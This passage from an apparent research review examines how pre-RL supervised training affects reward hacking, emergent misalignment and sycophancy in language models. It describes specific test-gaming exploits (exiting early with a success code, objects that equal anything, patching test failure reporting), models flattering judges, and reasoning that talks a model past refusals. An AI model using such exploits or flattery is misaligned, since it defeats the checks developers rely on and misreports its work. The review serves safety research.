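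In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest false-positive rate in only six, so an audit of the grader alone would have missed half of the first exploits. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common in the model's outputs and the other fooled the judge more often. In all six runs, the model first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

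The experiment also includes the kind of control that Countdown-Code lacked. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same 2,000 answers without replacing any, then trained it three times on hard problems against the most vulnerable judge. The model never learned an exploit in 300 steps. When the fine-tuning data contained the patterns, the model exploited that judge in all three runs. The supervised stage was otherwise the same, so the seeded answers caused the difference. Three runs of a small model can't show that a clean supervised stage is safe in general, especially when the model would have taken a very long time to find these patterns by chance.

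Problem difficulty mattered as much as the seeding. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the model exploited the judge in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones, even though some patterns on easy problems had high exposure. An accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones, because few honest answers in the group passed. This is good evidence that a cold start could reduce gaming by raising the honest success rate.

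The starting model had less influence later in training. In three of the four runs where the more common pattern dominated at first, the pattern that fooled the judge more often had replaced it by step 300. So a supervised stage may determine which exploit a model learns first, but whether that exploit lasts may depend on the grader.

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a larger share of a pattern in the SFT data made exploitation more likely. Exploitation tended to increase with the pattern's share, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). One likely reason is that being common doesn't help a pattern that the judge rejects.

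### Reading about exploits

A model can also know about an exploit without having practised it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied this case. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced Anthropic's method with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and describe the method in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

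Anthropic reports that it trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that described ways to cheat on coding tests. It then fine-tuned the model briefly on coding transcripts from an earlier production run and trained it with RL on coding tasks from its own production environments. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In another version, Anthropic skipped the documents and described the exploits in the prompt.

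Outsiders could not tell how far these results depended on Claude or on Anthropic's private training tasks. The AISI team used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, taken from before any assistant training, and OpenAI's finished GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Training had four steps:

1. The models trained on about 70,000 documents describing three exploits: ending the program early with a success code, returning an object that claims to equal anything, and adding a file that changes how the testing software reports failures.
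2. The researchers tested what the models now knew and how often they cheated.
3. The models went through SFT on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples.
4. RL rewarded them mainly for passing tests that all three exploits could defeat. The prompt said nothing about cheating.

Tests before RL measured the models' knowledge of the exploits separately from their use of them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on coding tasks with no hints, the trained models cheated extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

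After training on the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat during RL in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. When the researchers instead described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most of the settings tested.

The GPT-OSS result is surprising because gpt-oss-120b found exploits fairly easily in the 2026 experiment that used neither documents nor hints. The difference may come from the tasks, or from the two extra rounds of training that the AISI team gave GPT-OSS after OpenAI's own training. Whatever the reason, how susceptible the model looks can vary between environments.

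Emergent misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. The researchers averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over several evaluations and compared models that had learned to cheat with models trained the same way on tests without the loopholes. Olmo 32B became clearly more misaligned than its comparison model, averaging 6.3% and 5.7% in its two runs. Olmo 7B's averages were higher, at 12.8% and 10.0%, but its comparison model had also become more misaligned, so the difference was less certain. Most of the increase came from one scenario in which the model could frame a colleague for a violation. Training on the documents alone also raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B.

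That comparison shows how learning to cheat affects a model, but not whether the documents were needed. In all three of the AISI team's settings, the models had learned about the exploits from documents, the prompt or both.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four other models on documents about the testing environment, then with ordinary instruction tuning, and then with 500 steps of GRPO on hard programming problems. All four learned to cheat, but they used different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B changed how the testing software reported failures. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also ended programs early, but it started later in training and did so less often.

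The researchers then showed code from the cheating models to other coding agents and counted how often those agents copied the exploit. Some agents copied it in most of their submissions. When the researchers left either the documents or the RL out of training, copying was close to zero. This suggests that neither stage alone produced many of these exploits, although the copying rates don't measure how often the trained models cheated.

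Both teams ran clean SFT on ordinary assistant examples between the document training and RL, but it did not remove the models' knowledge of exploits or keep them from learning to cheat during RL. This makes it less likely that honest examples in a cold start would protect a model that had learned about exploits in pretraining. However, neither team's clean SFT focused on solving the RL tasks, so it may have done little to raise the rate at which the models solved them honestly.

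### Documents that approve of cheating

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to change the model's attitude toward reward hacking as well as its knowledge of it. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They mixed these documents in equal parts with ordinary pretraining text. They hoped that a model with this view would be less likely to become broadly misaligned if it later learned to cheat.

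The RL tasks were 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program could not pass. The RL prompt described the available exploits whether or not the model had read the documents. The model that had read the documents learned to cheat faster and more reliably, and was cheating in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the cheating rate reached about 100% by the end, with or without the documents.

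This is one of the few direct comparisons of how quickly a model learns to cheat with and without an earlier stage of training. It fits the expectation that earlier training can make a model cheat sooner without raising the final rate. Jose and Stastny attribute the speed to both the facts in the documents and their approving tone. The tone may have mattered more, since the prompt described the exploits whether or not the model had the earlier training, but testing that would require documents that describe the exploits without approving of them.

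The attempt to prevent misalignment failed. Before RL, the model's interview answers were favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged. After RL, its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's answers about a behaviour before RL are therefore a poor guide to how RL on that behaviour will change the model.

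Jose and Stastny were more successful when they created a new association. They trained the model on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it reasoned this way more often on ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor RL alone had much effect. A supervised stage before RL could also create associations that might not show until RL rewarded the related behaviour.

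### Practising exploits

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had models practise cheating on its set of about 750 coding problems. Each type of exploit had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker showed whether a solution really worked. The problem descriptions contained clues to the flawed checker's weakness, written to look like specifications, logs or error messages.

The team first tried RL directly, mostly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheating was genuine attempts with bugs that a weak checker had missed.

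The team then turned to SFT. It trained models for ten epochs on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13:

| Model after SFT | Exploits found when asked to look (%) | Exploits used when not asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | About 35 | Below 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | About 35 | About 25 |

If EleutherAI had tested only what the models could do on request, it would have missed the difference in unprompted use, which is the one that matters for ordinary RL.

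EleutherAI speculates that this difference explains why Qwen3 learned to cheat so slowly during RL. That is plausible, but the team did not run RL on the fine-tuned models. Qwen3-8B also cheated readily on Countdown-Code, where the same trick worked on every puzzle. Qwen3 may readily repeat an exploit it has seen but be slow to look for a different one. These results and the AISI team's results for GPT-OSS make it hard to rank model families by how prone they are to gaming, because the order depends on the exploit and on what the models learned beforehand.

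In a follow-up, EleutherAI watched GPT-OSS-20B learn to cheat through SFT, which it used as a cheaper and more predictable substitute for RL. At the first checkpoint, the model cheated in about 0.03% of attempts on exploit types outside its training data. By the last one measured, the rate was 61%. The researchers searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

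| Checkpoint | Successful exploits examined | With no such words in the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75 |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5 |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7 |

The exploits looked accidental at first and deliberate later. A developer who searches a cold-start model's reasoning for talk of cheating could therefore miss the exploits that RL will reinforce first. The first row is based on only four exploits, and a word search misses reasoning that describes a trick without naming it, but the change between the later checkpoints is large.

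EleutherAI also fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. When the copy later wrote out its reasoning, it produced working exploits about 34% of the time, and the reasoning generally contained an explicit intention to exploit the checker. So examples of cheating can affect how a model reasons even if they contain only the final code. Removing suspicious reasoning from cold-start data but keeping the answers therefore might not remove the effect.

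### Does a narrower model exploit its grader more?

A supervised stage can also affect gaming by making a model's outputs less varied. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that careful training before RL can make gaming worse by reducing this variety. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. A parameter, $\beta$, controls how closely the model stays to a reference copy. Developers might expect a high value to be safer because the model should produce the kind of answers its reward model was trained to score.

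The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with three values of $\beta$. They then ran RL on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward and checking the true accuracy separately. Their measure of gaming compares how far each has moved since the start:

$$G(t) = \frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\text{proxy}}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|r_{\text{true}}(0)| + \varepsilon}$$

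Here $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the score from the reward models, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The researchers summed $G$ over the training steps where it was positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for $\beta$ values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379.

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ narrows the model's outputs to similar answers in a region where the reward models disagree, and that RL then quickly leads to answers that some of those models score too highly. This could happen in principle, but their evidence for it is weak.

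The measurements do not show much narrowing. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are, was about 0.81–0.82 at all three values of $\beta$ and rose slightly during RL in the most conservative model. The paper's theoretical claim is that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09.

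The measure of gaming has problems too. $G$ was negative for most of training, which means that accuracy had usually improved more than the reward score, relative to where each began. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, $G$ fell to about −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy of zero. If so, any later correct answer would make $G$ very negative, and those steps would add nothing to the total. The least conservative model could then have the lowest gaming score because its starting accuracy was zero.

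The researchers report one total for each value of $\beta$ and no repeated runs. Three results fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the perfect ranking is not significant, although the paper describes it as significant. The researchers also used $\beta$ to set the strength of the KL penalty during RL, so the runs differed in more than their starting models.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of two warm starts is better evidence on narrowing. With Qwen2.5-3B on health questions, SFT and the alternative based on the teacher's token probabilities reached similar scores before RL, but the model had much lower entropy after SFT and gained less from RL. On science questions, the models that started from SFT were also the ones that learned to claim they had met the rubric.

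The teacher saw the rubric in both methods, so the teacher's access to it alone can't explain the difference. Less varied outputs might explain it. SFT also copies the teacher's complete answers, including any wording that reflects the rubric, and this could also explain it. Wang and colleagues caution that entropy does not by itself explain the difference in gains.

They also compared SFT followed by RL with RL alone, using a separate judge that had to quote evidence and gave no credit for unsupported claims of quality. For both Qwen2.5 sizes tested, SFT improved the final scores on all three benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 0.682 on science questions with SFT and 0.620 without. SFT can therefore lead to more useful answers even if RL also teaches the model to flatter its grader. With Llama-3.1-8B on health questions, however, SFT lowered the score from 0.602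 to 0.526.

### How close these experiments come to a real cold start

The experiments differ in what they gave the model before RL and how strongly they did so:

| Experiment | What the model gained | Share of the training examples | Closest counterpart in a developer's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay and colleagues | A higher chance of one output | 20% | A habit that SFT makes common |
| Lyu and colleagues | Practice in short answers that fool a judge | About 3–27% in total | SFT data with undetected cheating |
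| Golechha and colleagues | Knowledge of three exploits | 100% of the documents | Web pages about testing software |
| Jose and Stastny | Knowledge and approval of exploits | 50% of the documents | Pretraining text about how models should behave |
| EleutherAI | Practice in 13 types of exploit | 100% | SFT data made up entirely of cheating |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Preferences, and possibly narrower outputs | Not applicable | Preference training before RL |
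| Wang and colleagues | Answers written to satisfy a rubric | 100% | SFT on a stronger model's answers |

Wang and colleagues' SFT stage most resembles a developer's cold start, because a stronger teacher model wrote complete answers and nobody planted an exploit. It exaggerates one risk, though, because the teacher saw the same rubrics that the grader later used, whereas a teacher solving ordinary mathematics problems for a developer gets no such information. The examples in Wang and colleagues' study were also answers to health and science questions, not long chains of thought.

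Of these experiments, EleutherAI's exaggerates contamination the most. A 5,000-example cold start with 1% cheating would contain 50 demonstrations of cheating. EleutherAI used 371, repeated them ten times and included no honest solutions. Its results show how far a habit can spread under strong training, but they can't be used to estimate how often a typical cold start would create one.

The document experiments resemble pretraining more than a cold start. They use far more text about a few exploits than a developer would probably choose, but the situation is realistic because public documentation explains how testing software works. They may also understate the effect of a cold start, because a document only describes an exploit, while an SFT example trains the model to carry out the exploit in the format it will use during RL.

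Of these experiments, Lyu and colleagues' clean control is the closest to a cold start that contains no cheating. Gaming did not increase, but the model was trained on its own correct answers, so it did not learn a new style or way of reasoning from a teacher. Testing whether that matters would require the same control with a stronger model's reasoning as the SFT data, and enough RL for the model to find exploits by itself.

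## Whether reasoning demonstrations make answers more pleasing to graders

A cold start that contains no cheating can still change how a model writes, and graders may prefer the new style. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned base models on correct solutions to mathematics problems, then used three reward models to score the fine-tuned models' answers to everyday requests. The scores rose sharply, but most when the training examples contained no chain of thought.

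### Reward-model scores during fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues took 20,480 mathematics questions, sampled several responses to each from Qwen3-32B, and kept one correct response per question. They made a second dataset, Math-NoCoT-20k, by deleting the thinking from these responses and keeping the final step-by-step solutions. A third dataset contained long reasoning by Qwen3-32B about Countdown puzzles. Each training run lasted 640 steps, or eight passes through the data.

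The models then answered the 805 requests in AlpacaEval. The reward models scored only the text after the thinking, so they could not reward the reasoning itself. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training data | Step | Llama-based reward model | Skywork reward model | Mistral-based reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | −2.21 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Mathematics without reasoning | 40 | 1.21 | 19.70 | 7.30 |
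| Mathematics without reasoning | 640 | 1.43 | 20.96 | 7.73 |
| Mathematics with reasoning | 40 | −2.11 | 9.45 | 2.01 |
| Mathematics with reasoning | 640 | 0.05 | 15.51 | 5.57 |
| Puzzles with reasoning | 40 | −1.51 | 9.63 | 2.90 |
| Puzzles with reasoning | 640 | 0.25 | 13.92 | 5.34 |

Almost all of the gain from Math-NoCoT-20k came within 40 steps, after the model had trained on about half of the dataset. When the examples included reasoning, scores rose more slowly and ended lower.

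The three reward models' scores have no fixed unit and can't be compared with each other. Developers usually train a reward model so that an answer scoring $d$ points higher than another wins a comparison with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If that holds for the Llama-based model, the final gap of 1.38 between mathematics without reasoning and mathematics with reasoning corresponds to a win rate of about 80%. This estimate is rough because the gap is an average over many requests. Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, since the Skywork model is built on Llama too.

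It isn't clear why reasoning lowered the scores. One likely reason is that SFT trains on every token, and most of the tokens in a reasoning example are thinking. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B-Base wrote an average of about 5,300 tokens after training with reasoning and 815 after training without it. If the training examples had similar proportions, only about 15% of their tokens would have taught the model how to write an answer.

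The effect also depends on how long training lasts. When Qwen3-14B-Base trained on mathematics with reasoning, its score from the Llama-based model fell from 0.53 to −1.97 by step 20, then rose to 1.42 by the end. Two more runs gave similar results. At step 20 the model had seen about 5,000 examples, which is within the range DeepSeek gives for R1's cold start. Learning rates and the number of passes differ between developers, so R1 may not have followed the same pattern. But a short cold start could make a model's answers less appealing to graders, even if a longer one would improve them.

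### Did the models learn what graders like, or how to answer?

A reward model probably gives a base model lower scores for rambling or failing to answer, so some of the rise must come from fixing these faults. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After 40 training steps on Math-NoCoT-20k, it scored 38.2%. On another set of questions, the share of its answers that a separate judge rated helpful rose from 48.2% to 99.4% after the same 40 steps, and their average length fell from about 15,000 tokens to 749. The model's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by only 2.4 points.

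The gains were also largest for the weakest models. Over those 40 steps, the score from the Llama-based reward model rose by 5.15 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 3.42 for the 4-billion, 1.76 for the 8-billion and 1.44 for the 14-billion. One would expect this if much of the training went into teaching models to answer at all.

But the largest model also improved, although the judge had already rated 94.4% of its answers as helpful. A comparison with human-written solutions to the same questions suggests why. The table gives final scores from the Llama-based reward model:

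| Model | Base | Mathematics with reasoning | Mathematics without reasoning | Human-written solutions | Puzzles with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.13 | 0.92 | 1.85 | −0.70 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.11 | −0.45 | 1.36 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | −0.84 | 0.93 | 1.23 | −1.55 | 0.40 |

Training on question-answer pairs was therefore not enough to raise the score. The answers had to come from Qwen3-32B, or at least be better than the human ones. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B partly against a preference reward model, so its prose may already have suited such graders, and a model trained on its answers could learn to write the same way, even from solutions to geometry problems.

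The human-written solutions are an imperfect control because they were also lower in quality. Many were short or left out steps, and training on them cut Qwen3-14B's score on a programming benchmark from 37.5% to 20.4%. It also did not reliably teach the model to end its responses. On the questions used to judge helpfulness, Qwen3-14B averaged about 5,800 tokens after training on the human solutions and 530 after training on Qwen3-32B's.

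Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same questions, using a rule-based grader. It ended at 0.58 or 0.68 on the Llama-based reward model, depending on how they rewarded formatting, barely above the base model's 0.53. The judge rated at least 97% of its answers as helpful, so the model had no trouble answering. This looks like DeepSeek's results, where judged scores were much higher at Dev1 than at R1-Zero. SFT can teach a model to copy a teacher's way of presenting answers, which a rule that checks the final number does little to encourage. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

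To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same SFT on a model that already answers questions well. If its reward-model scores still rose, learning to answer could not be the reason. Ren and colleagues did not do this because they started from base models to avoid the effects of earlier assistant training. As another control, a model could rewrite Qwen3-32B's solutions in a plain style, with the same steps and level of detail. People would also have to rate the answers, since a higher score may mean that the answers are better.

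The evidence suggests that small base models mostly learned to answer, and that larger ones probably also learned something about presentation from their teacher. Neither effect depended on the chain of thought, so these results give little support to the idea that reasoning demonstrations in particular teach a model to please graders.

### An effect that did depend on the reasoning

The chain of thought mattered much more for harmful requests. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of them in a standard test, as judged by GPT-4.1. That rose to 23.3% after training on mathematics questions and final solutions without chains of thought, and to 53.7% after training on the same questions and solutions with chains of thought.

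In Ren and colleagues' example, the base model gives a short refusal. After training with reasoning, the model's reasoning mentions the danger and describes the request as "for educational purposes", and its answer gives the harmful details with some warnings. The researchers suggest that long reasoning teaches the model to look for a way past every obstacle, including refusal.

Arguing past a refusal is closer to a motive for gaming than a polished answer is. A model that does this might also argue its way past an instruction not to edit the tests. Ren and colleagues did not test for that, and complying with users is different from exploiting a grader. But their finding shows that training on honest mathematics examples can change how a model handles an unrelated rule.

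### Sycophancy from one checkpoint to the next

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with them against the evidence. It is one form of pleasing an evaluator, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each training stage of three small open models. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct:

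| Test | Base (%) | SFT (%) | Preference training (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the rise on the advice test, but RL accounts for more than half of the rise on the opinion test. Although this RL stage used "verifiable rewards", which suggests that its graders didn't score opinions, Ai2's RL for Olmo 3 Think included a language-model judge for chat. If the Instruct version's RL did too, that judge may have rewarded agreement.

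Yang and colleagues handled rambling base models better than Ren and colleagues did. They scored the base models only on coherent responses in the advice test. SFT still raised the rate by 27 to 35 points in all three models, so it changed what the models said to users as well as whether they answered.

Reasoning data had mixed effects in another of the models, Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Its developers trained it on reasoning data before SFT, in a stage that resembles a large cold start. It abandoned correct answers 65.9% of the time as a base model, 24.5% after the reasoning data and 53.4% after SFT. But most of its rise in agreement with users' opinions, from 71.4% to 91.8%, also came during the reasoning stage. The difference may arise because a model can check its arithmetic but has no comparable way to check an opinion, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

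They also searched the training data for the source of the behaviour. First they subtracted a model's internal activations on a non-sycophantic answer from those on a sycophantic one and averaged the differences, which gave a direction $\hat{v}$. Each training example $x$ then received the score

$$s(x) = (\bar a(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat v$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the model's average activation on the example and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT. Datasets about personas tended to score highest, and dry, factual ones lowest. If the score tracks what teaches sycophancy, ordinary assistant examples are a likelier source than mathematical reasoning. The researchers caution that a high score does not show that a dataset caused the behaviour.

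Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed Olmo 3 Think as well. They gave a model a short moral story, such as one about somebody who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree. Their measure is how much more often the model switches than after a neutral remark:

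$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\right]$$

Here $r$ is the planted verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and flip is the probability that the model abandons that verdict. The 7-billion-parameter base model already scored 0.54. Most of this appeared late in pretraining, when Ai2 added instruction data and the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. Later training for the Think version raised the score by roughly 0.15 or less, and training for the Instruct version lowered it by a similar amount.

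These figures probably don't capture what reasoning does to sycophancy, because the researchers left the Think model's thinking block empty. The test also counts every switch, including those from a bad verdict to a good one. The Instruct version also had a cold start, since Ai2 began its training from Think's SFT checkpoint.

The questions on which a model gives way under pressure may be better evidence of SFT's effect than how often it gives way. Huang and Cai calculated how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model gives way on, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. A score of 0 means the checkpoint adds nothing, and 1 means a perfect match. For Olmo 3 Think, the base model scored 0.04, the SFT checkpoint 0.89 and the preference-trained checkpoint 0.91. For the five RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT, the base model scored between 0.33 and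 0.94.

So SFT on reasoning largely replaced the base model's pattern, and later training mostly kept the new one, while RL alone often preserved the old one. This is the best evidence among the sycophancy results that a supervised stage can shape how a model responds to pressure after RL. But the result depends on the prompt format. The base model's score for the RL-Zero model trained on general chat was 0.81 with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, but 0.20 with the model's chat format.

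### Disagreement about preference training

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) place the main increase in Olmo 3 Instruct at preference training instead. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at that stage and stayed high through RL. Yang and colleagues found increases of only 2 to 4 points there. The rates Yang's team measured after SFT were all above 60% and could not have doubled, so the two teams must be measuring quite different behaviour.

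Huang and Cai's *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints from five model families. It finds that base models rarely give up a correct first answer when a user merely challenges it, and that the habit appears after later training. However, Huang and Cai supplied the first answer instead of having the model generate it, and a base model may have less reason to defend an answer it didn't produce.

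The way sycophancy entered during preference training is relevant to cold starts, regardless of how much entered. In most of the preference data, Ai2 paired a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained a model on only these pairs, and it became more sycophantic than the official checkpoint. They could predict a trained model's sycophancy from the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the answers.

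*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search of the preference data, using language-model judges and probes of the model's activations, that found very little sycophancy. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. A teacher's tendencies can evidently pass to a student through text that looks neutral. If SFT works in the same way, a developer could filter cold-start answers for correctness, language and tone and still pass on the teacher's tendency to agree. This is a guess, because preference training also teaches from the contrast with a rejected answer, which SFT lacks.

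### Mentions of graders in the reasoning

If a cold start taught models to think about graders, their reasoning might mention graders, tests or hidden scorers more often. A limited search found no published count of such mentions in the same model before and after RL. The closest counts are of words for checking and verification in general. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), these words became more common during GRPO training of Qwen3-4B-Base, both before and after the correct answer first appeared in the text.

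SFT has a similar effect. Ren and colleagues counted terms such as "verify", "edge case" and "test case" in Qwen3-14B's answers to programming problems. In correct answers, their frequency rose from 3.3 per 1,000 tokens in the base model to 10.1 after 40 steps of training on mathematical reasoning, then settled at 6.7. Most of the increase presumably reflects good practice. The prompt also asked for a program that "passes all tests", so a model could mention tests by restating its instructions.

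Longer reasoning adds to the problem. On the same benchmark, the average response grew from 765 tokens to about 12,500. If a model mentioned a grader at random, an average of 0.1 times per 1,000 tokens both before and after training, the increase in length alone would raise the share of responses with at least one mention from about 7% to 71%. Longer chains of thought can also raise the count of excuses such as "for educational purposes", because they have more room for them.

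Developers can also train a model to mention what influenced its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes an RL method that gives the highest reward when something inserted in the prompt affects the answer and the reasoning names that influence. This should make reasoning easier to monitor, but how often the model makes such statements after training partly reflects the reward for making them. A cold start can also change how the reasoning is worded, as DeepSeek's did.

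Mentioning the grader is therefore weak evidence of a model's motive. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that writes code to satisfy its grader mentions the grader in 30% of its reasoning transcripts, and one that programs honestly does so in 20%. If both kinds of model were equally likely at the outset, one transcript with a mention raises the probability of the grader-focused kind from 50% to 60%, and one without a mention lowers it to about 47%. Hundreds of transcripts would make the difference clear, but only to someone who already knew the usual rate for each kind.

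Another reason silence is weak evidence is that a model can exploit a grader without writing about it, as the experiments with Kimi K2.5 and o3 showed. Counts would be more useful if researchers took them per 1,000 tokens, on tasks whose prompts don't mention tests, and in models trained with and without a cold start. To test for motive, they would still need the belief-swapping method of Højmark and colleagues.
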